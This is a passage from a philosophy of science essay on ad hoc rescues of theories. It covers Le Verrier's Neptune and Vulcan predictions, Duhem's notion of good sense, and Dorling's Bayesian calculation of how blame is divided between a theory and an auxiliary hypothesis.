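The first meaning describes nearly every rescue, including the proposal of Neptune, so being ad hoc in that sense cannot be a fault. The proposer's motives are no better a guide. In *Moving Too Fast*, Scott (2011) imagines two scientists with the same evidence who propose the same hypothesis, one because it promises further predictions and the other because the president likes the old theory and will pay to save it. It would be odd to call the hypothesis ad hoc in only one of these cases.

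Under the third meaning, a hypothesis can stop being ad hoc within days. The hypothesis that Neptune existed would have been ad hoc on 22 September 1846 but not two days later. Hunt (2012), in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses*, argues that a label which scientists can withdraw after seeing later data is meaningless, and that in practice it expresses their individual aesthetic sense. The first claim goes too far, since "untested" also stops applying after a test and is still a meaningful word. But Hunt's point does show that the third meaning doesn't help anyone judge a rescue early, because good and bad rescues are both ad hoc until the results arrive.

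Later success does not always remove the complaint that a theory is ad hoc, either. Before the Higgs boson was found in 2012, some physicists called the theory behind it ad hoc because it had many quantities that they could set only by measurement, one of which had to take a suspiciously precise value. Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, points out that the discovery resolved neither problem. He also borrows an argument from the philosopher Eric Barnes about creationists who say that God put the fossils in the rocks. Every newly found fossil agrees with this claim, so in a loose sense it keeps gaining independent support, but nobody would call it less ad hoc.

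### Facts that scientists already knew

Most physicists would think it absurd to deny general relativity credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, even though astronomers had known about the anomaly since 1859. A rule that only new observations can support a theory would deny it that credit. In 1973 the philosopher Elie Zahar proposed amending Lakatos's demand for new facts. He wrote that a fact counts as new for a hypothesis if it "did not belong to the problem-situation which governed the construction of the hypothesis". In Worrall's summary, which Carrier quotes, "one can't use the same fact twice", once to build a theory and again to support it.

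Zahar thought that Mercury met this condition because Einstein had built his theory for other reasons and it then also explained the 43 arcseconds. But Einstein told a friend in 1907 that he hoped to explain Mercury's motion, and in 1913 he and Besso tested an earlier version of the theory against it. Mercury's motion was therefore one of the problems he was working on, so on a strict reading of Zahar's definition it should not count.

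Alan Musgrave raised a more general objection in 1974, that Zahar's definition gives two scientists different amounts of evidence for the same theory if they reached it by different routes. Carrier adds that historians often cannot establish the route. They have traced Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory of burning to another chemist's paper on sulphur and phosphorus, to the disappearance of heated diamonds, to bubbling in chemical reactions, to a general theory of gases, and to the weight that metals gain when heated. Under Zahar's definition, which facts support the theory depends on which of these origins is correct. Michael Gardner proposed more simply that a fact is new if the theorist did not know it, but this has the strange result that a theory gains merit when its author knows less.

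Worrall has also stated the idea in a form that does not depend on the theorist's intentions. A known fact supports a theory if the theory contains no adjustable quantity that someone could set to fit that fact. Mercury's orbit therefore supports general relativity, regardless of what Einstein hoped to explain, but it does not support Hall's adjusted exponent. A scientist can check this by looking at the equations on the day the theory is proposed.

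Carrier prefers to ask whether a hypothesis that explains one fact also explains a second, independent fact that its rival cannot. He counts a lawlike relation between two measurable quantities as a single fact, so repeating an experiment does not add another. In the seventeenth century, Evangelista Torricelli proposed that the weight of the air pushes liquids up a tube. This explained why suction pumps could not raise water more than about ten metres. It also implied that a denser liquid would rise less, and that any liquid would rise less on a mountain. Experiments confirmed both implications, so the hypothesis explained three facts.

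None of these amendments helps a rescue much, because the anomaly that prompts a rescue is the one fact its author certainly had in mind, and the author usually used it to set the rescue's adjustable quantities. The amendments are more useful for comparing a rescue with a rival theory, but in Mercury's case there was no successful rival until 1915.

### Fit with the rest of the theory

Some philosophers have looked for what makes a hypothesis ad hoc in its relation to the theory it protects. Jarrett Leplin proposed a set of conditions for ad hocness in 1975, which Votsis, in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters within*, groups under five headings. The most distinctive is "non-fundamentality", which means that the theory faces other problems that seem connected with the anomaly, and the hypothesis deals with only one of them. The concern is sensible, but Schindler objects that this condition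 cannot apply when the theory has only one known problem. Applying it also depends on seeing the connections. Physicists could connect Mercury's anomalous orbit with the conflict between Newton's instantaneous gravity and special relativity only after 1905, decades after the anomaly was reported in 1859.

Schindler's own definition is based on coherence, and counts a hypothesis as ad hoc if the anomaly is evidence for it but neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it. Venus, for example, never appears more than about 47 degrees from the Sun. Ptolemy's followers could reproduce this only by stipulating that the centre of Venus's epicycle always stays on the line between the Earth and the Sun, and nothing else in their astronomy explained why it should. In Copernicus's theory, Venus stays close to the Sun in the sky because its orbit lies inside the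 Earth's.

The definition also fits what Lorentz wrote about the contraction. He admitted in 1895 that there was "no reason" to assume, as his explanation required, that the forces holding matter together behave like electrical ones. Twenty years later he told Einstein that the hypothesis would have seemed less ad hoc if he had stressed this comparison with electrical forces more. He worried much more about finding a theoretical reason for the contraction than about whether anyone could test it.

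In Schindler's own examples, though, coherence is a poor guide to which rescues will succeed. If the Earth moves around the Sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift during the year, but sixteenth-century astronomers saw no shift. Copernicus replied that the stars are much farther away than anyone thought. This clashed with accepted astronomy, so Schindler counts it as ad hoc, but it was true. Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete amounts was ad hoc by the same standard, and quantum theory grew out of it. A rescue that coheres with a theory also shares that theory's faults, as with Vulcan, which fitted Newton's theory very well but did not exist.

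According to Scott, the fault lies in accepting a hypothesis too early. When evidence contradicts a theory, a scientist can abandon the theory, accept a hypothesis that removes the conflict, or leave the conflict unresolved for now. To judge a proposed rescue, she keeps the core of the theory and sets aside every auxiliary hypothesis that conflicts with the evidence or with the rescue. She may accept the rescue if the core, the remaining auxiliaries and the evidence together entail it or make it highly probable. Otherwise her acceptance is ad hoc, because she has chosen one of several possible repairs without sufficient reason.

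Scott's main example is Franciscus Linus, who believed that nature contains no vacuum. When a tube of mercury stood in a dish of mercury, a space appeared at the top of the tube. Linus announced that an invisible substance, the funiculus, filled the space and held the mercury up. But the glass might have had tiny holes, or the mercury might have given off a vapour, so Scott thinks Linus should have left the question open. Scott objects only to accepting such a hypothesis, not to testing it.

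Scott counts neither Neptune nor Vulcan as ad hoc, which seems too generous for Vulcan. Le Verrier's calculations in 1859 did not distinguish one planet from many small bodies, so by Scott's definition he accepted more than they supported when he endorsed Lescarbault's planet a few months later. Astronomers could have noticed this at the time. A claim about unseen matter near the Sun would have been safer, but even that follows only if Newton's law is correct. Scott's definition assumes that the core of the theory is correct, and in Mercury's case the core, Newton's law, was wrong.

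### What scientists think

In *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, Schindler surveyed 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and, for comparison, 86 philosophers of science. He recruited them through mailing lists, social media and heads of department, and all of them had a doctorate or were studying for one. He asked them what is better evidence for a theory, and he asked about the use of ad hoc hypotheses. In a third question, he described such hypotheses as ones that people introduce to save a theory from refutation, and asked what else identifies them. The table shows the percentage of each group that chose or agreed with each answer.

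| | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Better evidence for a theory** | | | |
| New phenomena it correctly predicts | 54.7 | 36.4 | 54.7 |
| Known phenomena it explains | 11.7 | 21.1 | 12.8 |
| Both count the same | 33.6 | 42.5 | 32.6 |
| **Use of ad hoc hypotheses** | | | |
| Never | 26.2 | 24.6 | 18.6 |
| Under certain circumstances | 54.2 | 62.9 | 61.6 |
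| Nothing to worry about | 19.6 | 12.5 | 19.8 |
| **What marks a hypothesis as ad hoc** | | | |
| No independent empirical support | 60.3 | 59.6 | 67.5 |
| Many free parameters | 54.2 | 59.3 | 51.2 |
| Not testable | 50.9 | 48.2 | 44.2 |
| Does not cohere with what we know | 43.5 | 40.0 | 39.5 |

A small majority of natural scientists preferred successful predictions, but social scientists did not. Schindler's explanation is that nobody can adjust a theory to fit data that do not exist yet, so a successful prediction guarantees that the theorist did not fudge the fit. The most popular mark of an ad hoc hypothesis was a lack of independent support, but every new rescue lacks such support until someone tests it. Schindler's own coherence account came last in all three groups. Of the 97 natural scientists who specified when they would allow ad hoc hypotheses, 16 said that the hypothesis must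 be testable, which is close to Popper's rule, and 17 said that it should help to develop a new theory.

The respondents were volunteers, and what scientists say about evidence may differ from how they treat it. Worrall's historical work suggests that it sometimes does. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light led to the surprising prediction that a bright spot would appear at the centre of a disc's shadow. Experiment confirmed this, but the French judges who awarded him a prize paid more attention to how well he explained diffraction patterns they already knew about.

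### Applying the rule to Neptune and Vulcan

Worrall regards the two planets as equals when Le Verrier proposed them, since both had further consequences that observers could check. The four meanings of "ad hoc" do not separate them either:

| Meaning of "ad hoc" | Neptune, early September 1846 | Vulcan, September 1859 |
|---|---|---|
| Made for the purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Not independently testable | No | No for a planet; nearly so for a swarm of tiny bodies |
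| Tested without success | Yes, because Challis had not yet recognised a planet | Yes, because regular observers of the Sun had established no planet |
| Not fitting the rest of the theory | No | No |

Hall's change to the exponent in Newton's law of gravity and Seeliger's proposal of dust near the Sun also had testable consequences, and both were wrong. If Popper's rule was supposed to pick out the true rescues, it failed for at least three proposed explanations of Mercury's orbit.

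The rule works better if one asks how much a rescue rules out. Uranus's errors pointed in a definite direction and Mercury's steady advance did not, so the Neptune hypothesis required a planet in one particular part of the sky, while the Vulcan hypothesis allowed one almost anywhere along a range of orbits. Anyone who compared the two papers could have seen this difference before the searches began.

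But a rescue that forbids more is not more likely to be true. On Popper's own measure, content goes up as probability goes down. A planet somewhere beyond Uranus is more probable than a planet beyond Uranus in a particular ten degrees of sky, because the second claim includes the first and adds to it. The precise prediction of Neptune's position was a reason to look for the planet, since the search would be short and the result clear. Peirce compared what a test might gain with the time and effort it would take, and precise content reduces that time and effort. Galle found Neptune in one night, whereas astronomers took almost fifty years to rule out a planet inside Mercury's orbit.

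Popper's rule is therefore best read as advice about what to test. Velikovsky's appeal to collective amnesia was not worth a historian's time, because no result could have counted against it. Vulcan was worth looking for in 1859, although the lack of earlier sightings made a large planet unlikely. The rule would be too strict as a ban, because some true ideas can't be tested directly when they are first proposed. In 1930 Pauli feared that nobody would ever detect the neutrino, and no sixteenth-century instrument could measure the distances Copernicus needed for the stars.

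## Duhem's view that trained judgement decides

The Neptune and Vulcan hypotheses were both testable, so Popper's rule could not distinguish between them. Duhem, writing a generation before Popper, thought no rule could do so. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the book that contains *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he argued that scientists settle such cases by a trained judgement he called good sense. If he was right, some people may be able to tell a promising rescue from a hopeless one before anyone knows the outcome, even if they cannot explain how.

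### Two physicists and a failed prediction

Duhem imagines two physicists whose theory has failed a test. The first keeps the basic hypotheses, adding corrections and citing sources of error until the theory fits the results. The second replaces one of the basic hypotheses. Neither choice violates logic, and if both revised theories agree with the experiments, both physicists can logically be satisfied with their work. But others can still reasonably prefer one physicist's work. It may be hasty to overturn a large and orderly theory when a small correction would do. It may also be childish, Duhem writes, to keep propping up "the worm-eaten columns of a building tottering in every part" when a simpler theory could replace the old one.

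Duhem gives an example of each situation. Suppose that precise instruments show a falling weight's acceleration changing slightly, although it should be constant under the law of free fall. A physicist could reject the law, but almost everyone would blame air resistance. Duhem agrees with them, because rejecting the law would destroy a theory that accounts for many experiments, while such corrections have worked so often that this one is likely to work too. In optics the bold choice was better. For thousands of years people were certain that light travels in straight lines through a uniform medium, and surveyors relied on this to find a straight line. When Francesco Grimaldi observed in the seventeenth century that light spreads slightly around obstacles, physicists blamed some source of error. They made remarkable progress once they gave up the principle that light travels in straight lines.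 Good sense therefore can't be a fixed preference for small repairs or for large ones.

Duhem says little about how good sense works, but he is clear that vanity damages it, by making a physicist too lenient with his own theory and too harsh on a rival's. A good judge must be impartial as well as skilled in mathematics and experiment. In lectures from 1915, which Bhakthavatsalam (2017) quotes in *Duhemian good sense and agent reliabilism*, Duhem compared this judgement to a court's. If a researcher expects an injection to kill rabbits and one injected rabbit survives, she need not drop her idea at once, because something may have gone wrong with that injection, but she has to weigh the evidence on both sides.

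### Biot and the particles of light

Duhem's main historical example is the French physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot, who defended Newton's theory that light consists of tiny, fast particles. In this theory, water attracts the particles and speeds them up as they enter, which bends the ray. The refractive index of water, about 1.33, should then equal the speed of light in water divided by its speed in air, so light should travel a third faster in water. Fresnel's wave theory inverts the ratio, so light should travel a quarter slower in water.

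For years Biot answered Fresnel's experiments with corrections and extra hypotheses. According to Duhem, he gave up after Foucault found in 1850 that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Biot could logically have held out by changing an auxiliary hypothesis, but Duhem thinks that would have shown a lack of good sense.

This example is weak evidence that good sense can identify the better theory before the evidence settles the matter. Duhem cites no document showing that Biot changed his mind, and most physicists had already adopted the wave theory by the time of Foucault's experiment in 1850. If the right choice became clear only with Foucault's result, the experiment settled the matter and judgement added little. If it was clear by the 1830s, Biot had lacked good sense for a long time, and Duhem does not explain how a physicist in 1820 could have known whether Biot or Fresnel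 had it.

### Whether good sense justifies a choice

Recent philosophers disagree about whether a scientist's good sense gives anyone a reason to accept her choice. David Stump argued in 2007 that it does. He compared Duhem with virtue epistemologists, who explain a belief's justification by the intellectual character of the person who holds it. On this reading, an impartial, sober and courageous scientist chooses well without a complete set of rules, much as a good person acts well, and a theory deserves acceptance because such a scientist chose it.

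Ivanova objected that Duhem used good sense only to explain, after the event, why physicists' choices turn out well. Later evidence, especially a successful new prediction, justifies the choice. She also asked how anyone could settle a dispute between two scientists who both claim good sense but choose different theories. If only later evidence can settle it, good sense doesn't help them when they have to decide.

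Ian Kidd defended Stump in 2011 by treating good sense as a matter of intellectual responsibility. Fairweather explains in *The epistemic value of good sense* that, on such readings, a choice is virtuous because the scientist responds properly to values such as objectivity, whether or not the choice succeeds. Colleagues could observe this conduct before the outcome is known. But a scrupulously fair scientist can still pick the wrong theory, so they cannot judge from her conduct alone how likely she is to be right.

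Fairweather holds that good sense singles out one of the theories that fit the evidence, and that later evidence then supports it. He argues that evidence could never single one out. Suppose that theories H₁ and H₂ both fit today's results, and a new experiment favours H₁. A defender of H₂ can change an auxiliary hypothesis to fit the new result, and can do the same after the next experiment. The list of candidates would never get shorter unless somebody had already set H₂ aside. Bhakthavatsalam replies that a future result might still single out one theory. This seems right because, as Laudan pointed out, nothing guarantees that H₂'s defenders will find a change that explains the new result.

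Fairweather also sees a difficulty in Duhem's emphasis on impartiality. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, a perfectly impartial judge has no reason to prefer either. Quine's solution was to favour the theory one already holds. Duhem can avoid that solution only if people with good sense consider something besides fit, such as how complicated the repairs have become. He thought simplicity and elegance influence physicists, but he called such grounds "essentially subjective" and said they vary between periods and schools.

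Bhakthavatsalam defends Stump's conclusion with agent reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a stable and reliable ability of the believer. People trust good eyesight, for example, without knowing how it works. The ability has to be stable because a process can be accurate by luck. In an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a brain lesion causes someone to believe that she has a brain lesion. Her belief is true, but she has no evidence for it and did not reach it through any skill. Good sense comes from talent and practice, so Bhakthavatsalam thinks it helps to justify a choice even before a new prediction succeeds.

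But an optician can test eyesight against a chart whose letters she already knows, and Duhem offers no such test of good sense. Bhakthavatsalam argues that good sense is justified because its nature is to weigh the pros and cons with mature consideration. Careful weighing is a reason to respect a judgement, but it does not show how often such judgements are correct. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, likewise object that good sense offers no epistemically justified criteria for choosing.

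Past success would not prove good sense reliable either. Fairweather points out in a footnote that if scientists had chosen the rival theory, later evidence might have supported it, or they might have adjusted its auxiliary hypotheses until it fitted. Good sense would then seem reliable whichever theory they had picked.

### Judgement in a community

Ivanova and Paternotte (2012), in *Theory Choice, Good Sense and Social Consensus*, suggest that good sense helps a whole field agree sooner. They rely on mathematical results showing that, under certain conditions, people who see the same evidence end up with similar beliefs however much they disagreed at first. The closer their opinions are at the start, the sooner they agree. Vanity and self-interest pull scientists in different directions, so impartiality brings their opinions closer together. This explains why Duhem thought impartial scientists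 would make faster progress.

Ivanova and Paternotte concede that scientists can agree and still be wrong. Impartial astronomers might have agreed sooner that Vulcan existed. Quick agreement can also do harm. Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens have argued that a field often does better when its members spread their work over several theories, and a stubborn supporter of a neglected theory can be useful even if she judges its prospects badly.

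Shaw (2021), in *Duhem on Good Sense and Theory Pursuit*, argues that good sense tells scientists when to stop developing a theory, not which one to believe or start working on, and that the debate has misunderstood this. Shaw takes literally Duhem's own heading, which calls good sense the judge of hypotheses "which ought to be abandoned". When physicists gave up the particle theory of light, they did not thereby prove the wave theory, since light might have been neither particle nor wave. Before work on a theory starts, Duhem asks only that its hypotheses not contradict themselves or one another, and that together they yield the known experimental laws. Philippe Mongin had made the related suggestion in 2009 that good sense is a feeling for when it becomes unreasonable to cling to a theory.

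On Shaw's reading, a judgement of good sense counts only when scientists have developed the theory far enough to see where it is heading, when most of the field agrees, and when its members know the history of their subject. This fits Duhem's remark that the cautious physicist may not condemn the bold one "in advance". But these conditions make good sense nearly useless for judging a new rescue, because the first two take time to meet. Even a late consensus may be premature. Shaw mentions, for example, Hasok Chang's argument that chemists were too quick to abandon phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies supposedly released.

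Duhem's own career suggests that knowing the history of a science is not enough to judge its theories well, although anyone can check early whether a scientist has that knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* describes his work on medieval science as groundbreaking, and few physicists have known the history of physics better. Yet he criticised James Clerk Maxwell for adding a new quantity, the displacement current, to electrical theory when no well-established observation required it. Maxwell used that quantity to predict electromagnetic waves, which Heinrich Hertz produced in the 1880s. Duhem also opposed atomic theory until his death in 1916, by which time most physicists had accepted atoms.

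### Le Verrier's two judgements

If good sense is a stable trait, as the virtue and reliability readings assume, Le Verrier should have had it both in 1846, when he predicted Neptune, and in 1859, when he turned to Mercury. His success with Neptune also gave his colleagues an excellent reason to trust his judgement in 1859.

Le Verrier was hardly open-minded in 1846, when he accused other astronomers of following their imagination and left Airy's doubts about the law of gravity untested. This weakens the reply a defender of Duhem might make, that success had made him vain by 1859. If Galle had found no planet, historians could have cited Le Verrier's conduct in 1846 as evidence of vanity. His reasoning had not become worse by 1859 either. Both times he protected a law that had survived many earlier anomalies, and Duhem gives the same reason for blaming air resistance when a weight doesn't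 fall as expected. Le Verrier's reason was stronger in 1859, because Newton's law had since passed another test with the discovery of Neptune.

One failure does not show that Le Verrier lacked good sense, since even a reliable judge is sometimes wrong. A judge who is right about 80 per cent of rescues has a 32 per cent chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) of being right about exactly one of two independent cases. Someone who tosses a coin has a 50 per cent chance. One success and one failure are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely from a coin-tosser as from the reliable judge, which is very weak evidence that Le Verrier was guessing.

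Someone who believed in every unseen planet would also have been right in one of the two cases, as would someone who doubted them all. To show judgement, a scientist has to be more confident in the rescues that succeed than in those that fail. Le Verrier's papers contain some sign of this, since he claimed much less about Mercury in September 1859 than he had about Uranus in 1846. But a few months later he endorsed Lescarbault's planet, which he knew was too light to explain the anomaly. Astronomers could have spotted this mistake at the time by comparing the planet's mass with the mass required, without assessing his character.

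### What a track record would need

The best evidence for good sense would be judgements that scientists recorded in advance and that regularly proved more accurate than guesswork. Each scientist would state the probability that a particular rescue would pass a particular test by a certain date. For example, an astronomer in 1900 might have given a 5 per cent chance that photographs of the next three eclipses would show a planet inside Mercury's orbit. The judgements should be checked against observations, not a theory's later popularity, because scientists' choices affect which theories become popular.

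The organisers would have to choose the judges before the results came in, and the different readings of Duhem suggest different ways to choose them. On Stump's reading, scientists whose colleagues rate them as impartial should do better than others. Shaw's reading suggests comparing scientists who know the history of their field with equally skilled ones who do not, and asking both groups when to stop work on a theory. If Bhakthavatsalam is right that good sense is a stable ability, the people who do best on the first half of the cases should also do well on the second half.

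The judges would also have to beat simple rules, such as always keeping the established theory. If nine out of ten small rescues succeed, someone who approves every one will be right 90 per cent of the time without showing any judgement. The record would have to be long, too. If half the rescues succeed, it takes roughly 40 independent cases to reliably tell a judge who is right 70 per cent of the time from someone who is guessing.

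No astronomer judges 40 unseen planets in a lifetime, but scientists in laboratories constantly make small rescues, such as blaming a result on a leak or a contaminated sample, and researchers already ask scientists to forecast experimental results. But skill with small rescues might not carry over to cases like Mercury's, where the theory itself was wrong. A scientist could build an excellent record of judging whether instruments were faulty without ever having to consider whether a theory was wrong.

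## The Bayesian view that blame can be calculated

A physicist with good sense may be unable to explain why she blames one assumption for a failed prediction and not another. Bayesians think she can calculate how much to blame each. She has to state how strongly she believes the theory and the auxiliary hypothesis, and how probable the anomaly would be if either were false. The rules of probability then determine how much less confident she should be in each.

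### Degrees of belief and odds

Bayesians measure the strength of a belief as a probability between 0 and 1. Odds are often easier to work with. They are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 gives odds of 9, and a probability of 0.6 gives odds of 1.5. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the probability again. For odds of 9, that is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9.

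When new evidence E arrives, a Bayesian changes her odds on a theory T by the rule

new odds on T = old odds on T × P(E if T is true) / P(E if T is false).

If E is 20 times as probable under T as under its rivals, someone who began with even odds on T should end with odds of 20 to 1, a probability of about 0.95.

Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, summarises two kinds of argument for reasoning this way. One is that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose money, and the other is that her beliefs will be less accurate than they could have been. He adds that the arguments for the updating rule are more controversial than those for having consistent beliefs at any one time. Neither argument shows whether 0.9 was a sensible probability to start from.

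### The speeding-up of the Moon

Since 1695 astronomers had suspected the Moon was speeding up, because ancient eclipse records did not quite fit its modern motion. In 1749 Richard Dunthorne estimated the size of the effect. Compared with a steady pace, the Moon gains about 10 arcseconds in one century, 40 in two and 90 in three. In 1787 Pierre-Simon Laplace used Newton's theory to derive a figure that matched the whole observed effect. He attributed it to the other planets, which are slowly making the Earth's orbit more circular. This slightly weakens the Sun's disturbance of the Moon and lets the Moon move faster.

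In his 1853 paper *On the secular variation of the moon's mean motion*, Adams found that Laplace had left out terms that mattered. With those terms included, Newton's theory yielded only about 6 arcseconds, little more than half of what astronomers observed. Other specialists disputed the correction for several years before accepting it.

Astronomers kept Newton's theory and eventually blamed their assumption that the Earth rotates at a constant rate. They measured time by this rotation, so if the Earth were slowing down, each day would be slightly longer and the Moon would travel slightly farther in it. The Moon would then seem to speed up even if it did not. In the 1860s Charles-Eugène Delaunay and William Ferrel independently suggested that friction from the tides slows the Earth's rotation. They were right about this, although astronomers took some time to accept how large the effect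 was.

The philosopher Jon Dorling noticed that astronomers took the same observation as a triumph for Newton's theory when Laplace seemed to have explained it, and as a minor embarrassment when Adams showed that he had not. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that the rules of probability required this uneven treatment, even though it looks like bias.

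### Dorling's calculation

Let T be Newton's theory as astronomers applied it to the Moon and planets. Let H be the auxiliary hypothesis that nothing was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter, including tidal friction, permanent winds, the growth of mountains and changes in the upper atmosphere. Let E be the observed speeding-up. Dorling supposes that a typical mid-nineteenth-century astronomer gave T a probability of 0.9 and H 0.6, and that learning whether one was true would not have changed her opinion of the other.

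She then needs the probability of E under each combination of T and H. Adams had shown that E cannot happen if both are true. If H is false, something unknown is disturbing the Earth's rotation. Nobody could calculate its effect, so Dorling gives it a 1 in 20 chance of having the right direction and roughly the right size, whether or not T is true.

In the remaining case, H is true and T is false. Some rival to Newton's theory would then have to make the Moon really speed up, and most serious rivals could not. In any theory where the forces depend only on distance, the equations work equally well forwards and backwards in time and produce no lasting acceleration. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel do produce one, but Laplace had shown that it would be vastly too large unless gravity travelled enormously faster than light. Dorling guesses that an astronomer would have given only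 1/50 of her belief in Newton's rivals to theories that could produce the right kind of effect. Those theories would still have only a 1 in 20 chance of getting the amount right.

The table multiplies each starting belief by the chance of E. The last column divides each product by their total, 0.02006.

| Combination | Belief before | Chance of E | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, H true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
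| T true, H false | 0.36 | 1/20 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| T false, H true | 0.06 | 1/1,000 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| T false, H false | 0.04 | 1/20 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

The astronomer's belief in Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to 0.897, while her belief that nothing was disturbing the Earth's rotation falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

The factor of 1/20 appears in every row that survives, so it cancels out. Write r for the share of belief in T's rivals that goes to rivals predicting the anomaly without giving up H, which is 1/50 here. The whole calculation then reduces to two formulas:

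- new odds on T = old odds on T ÷ (1 + r × odds on H)
- new odds on H = old odds on H × r × P(T is false)

For the Moon, the odds on T fall from 9 to about 8.7 (9 ÷ 1.03), and the odds on H fall from 1.5 to 0.003 (1.5 × 1/50 × 0.1).

If Laplace had been right, T and H together would have predicted E, and the chance in the first row of the table would have been 1 instead of 0. The odds on T would then have risen from 9 to about 271, a probability of 0.996. The precision of the observation matters because a rough match would have been easier to get by luck. A scientist who starts at 0.9 can therefore reasonably treat the success as important and the failure as trivial.

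Dorling's comparison makes the position of the astronomers of 1853 look a little better than it was. Many of them had believed for decades that Laplace's explanation was correct. Anyone who had counted it in Newton's favour had to give up that gain and lower the odds on Newton's theory from 271 to 8.7. The odds fell by a factor of about 31, although the probability fell only from 0.996 to 0.897.

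### How the rivals decide the blame

Newton's theory starts out more probable than H here, but Dorling later found that this matters much less to the theory's survival than r does, though he had thought it important when he first published the example in 1979. The next table repeats the calculation with larger values of r, and then with the two starting probabilities exchanged.

| T before | H before | r | T after | H after |
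|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/50 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1/50 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1/2 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

When r is 1/50, H takes nearly all the blame, even if it began as the more probable of the two. Hardly any rival to T can explain the anomaly either, so replacing T would not help, and the fault probably lies with H. When r is 1, every rival predicts the anomaly, and the blame falls on whichever assumption was less probable to begin with. The starting probabilities therefore matter much more when the rivals explain the anomaly well.

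This also makes the Moon example fairly robust. Dorling thinks real astronomers' confidence in H ranged from a little below 0.5 to about 0.99. With P(T) at 0.9 and r at 1/50, even an astronomer who starts with 0.99 for H ends with 0.75 for Newton's theory and 0.165 for H.

Dorling contrasts the Moon case with failed predictions in the social sciences, where he thinks plausible rivals usually predict the awkward result. Karl Marx, for example, predicted that workers' living standards would fall over the long run under capitalism. Living standards rose, as most rival theories expected, so r was close to 1. Marx also needed to be almost certain of his auxiliary hypotheses, for instance that workers would gain no real power within the system, because otherwise he could not have predicted a revolution. Suppose a follower gave Marx's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliaries 0.95. With r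 at 1, the odds on the theory fall from 9 to 9/20, a probability of 0.31. Blaming the auxiliaries would have been as logically legitimate as blaming the Earth's rotation, but it would have protected the theory much less.

Two examples, Marx and Freud, are weak evidence for a claim about the social sciences in general. But the comparison does identify something people can check before they know whether a rescue is true, namely whether the theory's published rivals had predicted the anomaly.

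The calculation can also go against the scientists' hopes. In the 1970s physicists tested quantum theory against local hidden-variable theories, in which particles carry definite properties and do not influence one another at a distance. Quantum theory predicted correlations between measurements that the local theories ruled out. Richard Holt's experiment did not find these correlations. John Clauser then found them with a different apparatus, although he could see nothing wrong with Holt's.

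Dorling guesses that both men slightly favoured hidden variables and trusted Holt's apparatus more than Clauser's. He gives quantum theory a starting probability of 0.45, Holt's apparatus a 0.8 chance of being sensitive enough, and Clauser's a 0.5 chance. Holt's result lowers the probability of quantum theory to 0.14. It also lowers confidence in his apparatus to 0.69, because an insensitive apparatus would have missed the correlations anyway. If there was only a 1 per cent chance that Clauser's correlations were an accident, his result then raises the probability of quantum theory to 0.89 and lowers confidence in Holt's apparatus to below 0.1. The physicists could see, without knowing which theory was true, that a fault was more likely to hide a correlation than to create one.

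### Strevens and the charge of begging the question

Michael Strevens argued in 2001 that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution. Dorling's astronomer has to say how probable the anomaly is if Newton is right and H is wrong, and how probable it is if the reverse is true. A sceptic can reply that these numbers already depend on a view about where the blame belongs, and that nobody has shown which numbers are correct.

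Strevens proposed a calculation that does without them. A failed prediction shows that T and H are not both true, so he asked how much that fact alone should lower belief in T. The answer is

P(T) × (1 − P(H if T is true)) / (1 − P(H if T is true) × P(T)).

With prior probabilities of 0.9 for T and 0.6 for H, this comes to 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.46, or 0.78. The probability of T always falls, but it falls less the more probable T was beforehand and more the more certain H was. If H was completely certain, the probability of T falls to zero.

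The figure of 0.78 also appears in the table above, where r is 1, because Strevens's formula gives the same result as Dorling's whenever every rival predicts the anomaly. In that case, the three surviving combinations of T and H make the anomaly equally probable, so observing it shows only that T and H are not both true.

In 2005 Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected that Strevens's simplification is far stronger than it appears, and that it oversimplifies Duhem's problem. In the case of the Moon, astronomers learned in 1853 that Newton's theory and H could not both be true, but they also had a particular result that hardly any rival to Newton's theory could produce. A calculation that leaves this out makes Newton's theory look worse than it should.

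Strevens answered that Fitelson and Waterman had mischaracterised his assumptions. His formula is meant to isolate the part of a failed prediction's effect that comes from refuting T and H together. For the Moon, the refutation lowers the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.78, and the rivals' failure to predict the anomaly raises it to 0.897. Gershman reports that Strevens acknowledged such further effects but thought they were probably rare. If Dorling is right about physics, they are common there, because a good theory's rivals often cannot explain its anomalies either.

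The further effects can even outweigh the refutation. Dorling's example is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested whether magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. In his account, the result matched the theory's prediction except for an error of a factor of two, which nobody could explain. Suppose the odds against a mysterious disturbance were 1,000 to 1, and the chance of getting such a result without the currents was 1 in 100,000. The failed prediction then multiplies the odds on the theory by about 100. Physicists accepted the result as support, and relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the discrepancy.

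The exchange raises no serious problem for the mathematics of Dorling's formula. Strevens's version needs fewer inputs, but a sceptic can still ask why anyone should give Newton's theory a prior probability of 0.9, which is the question Deborah Mayo pressed hardest.

### Mayo's objection

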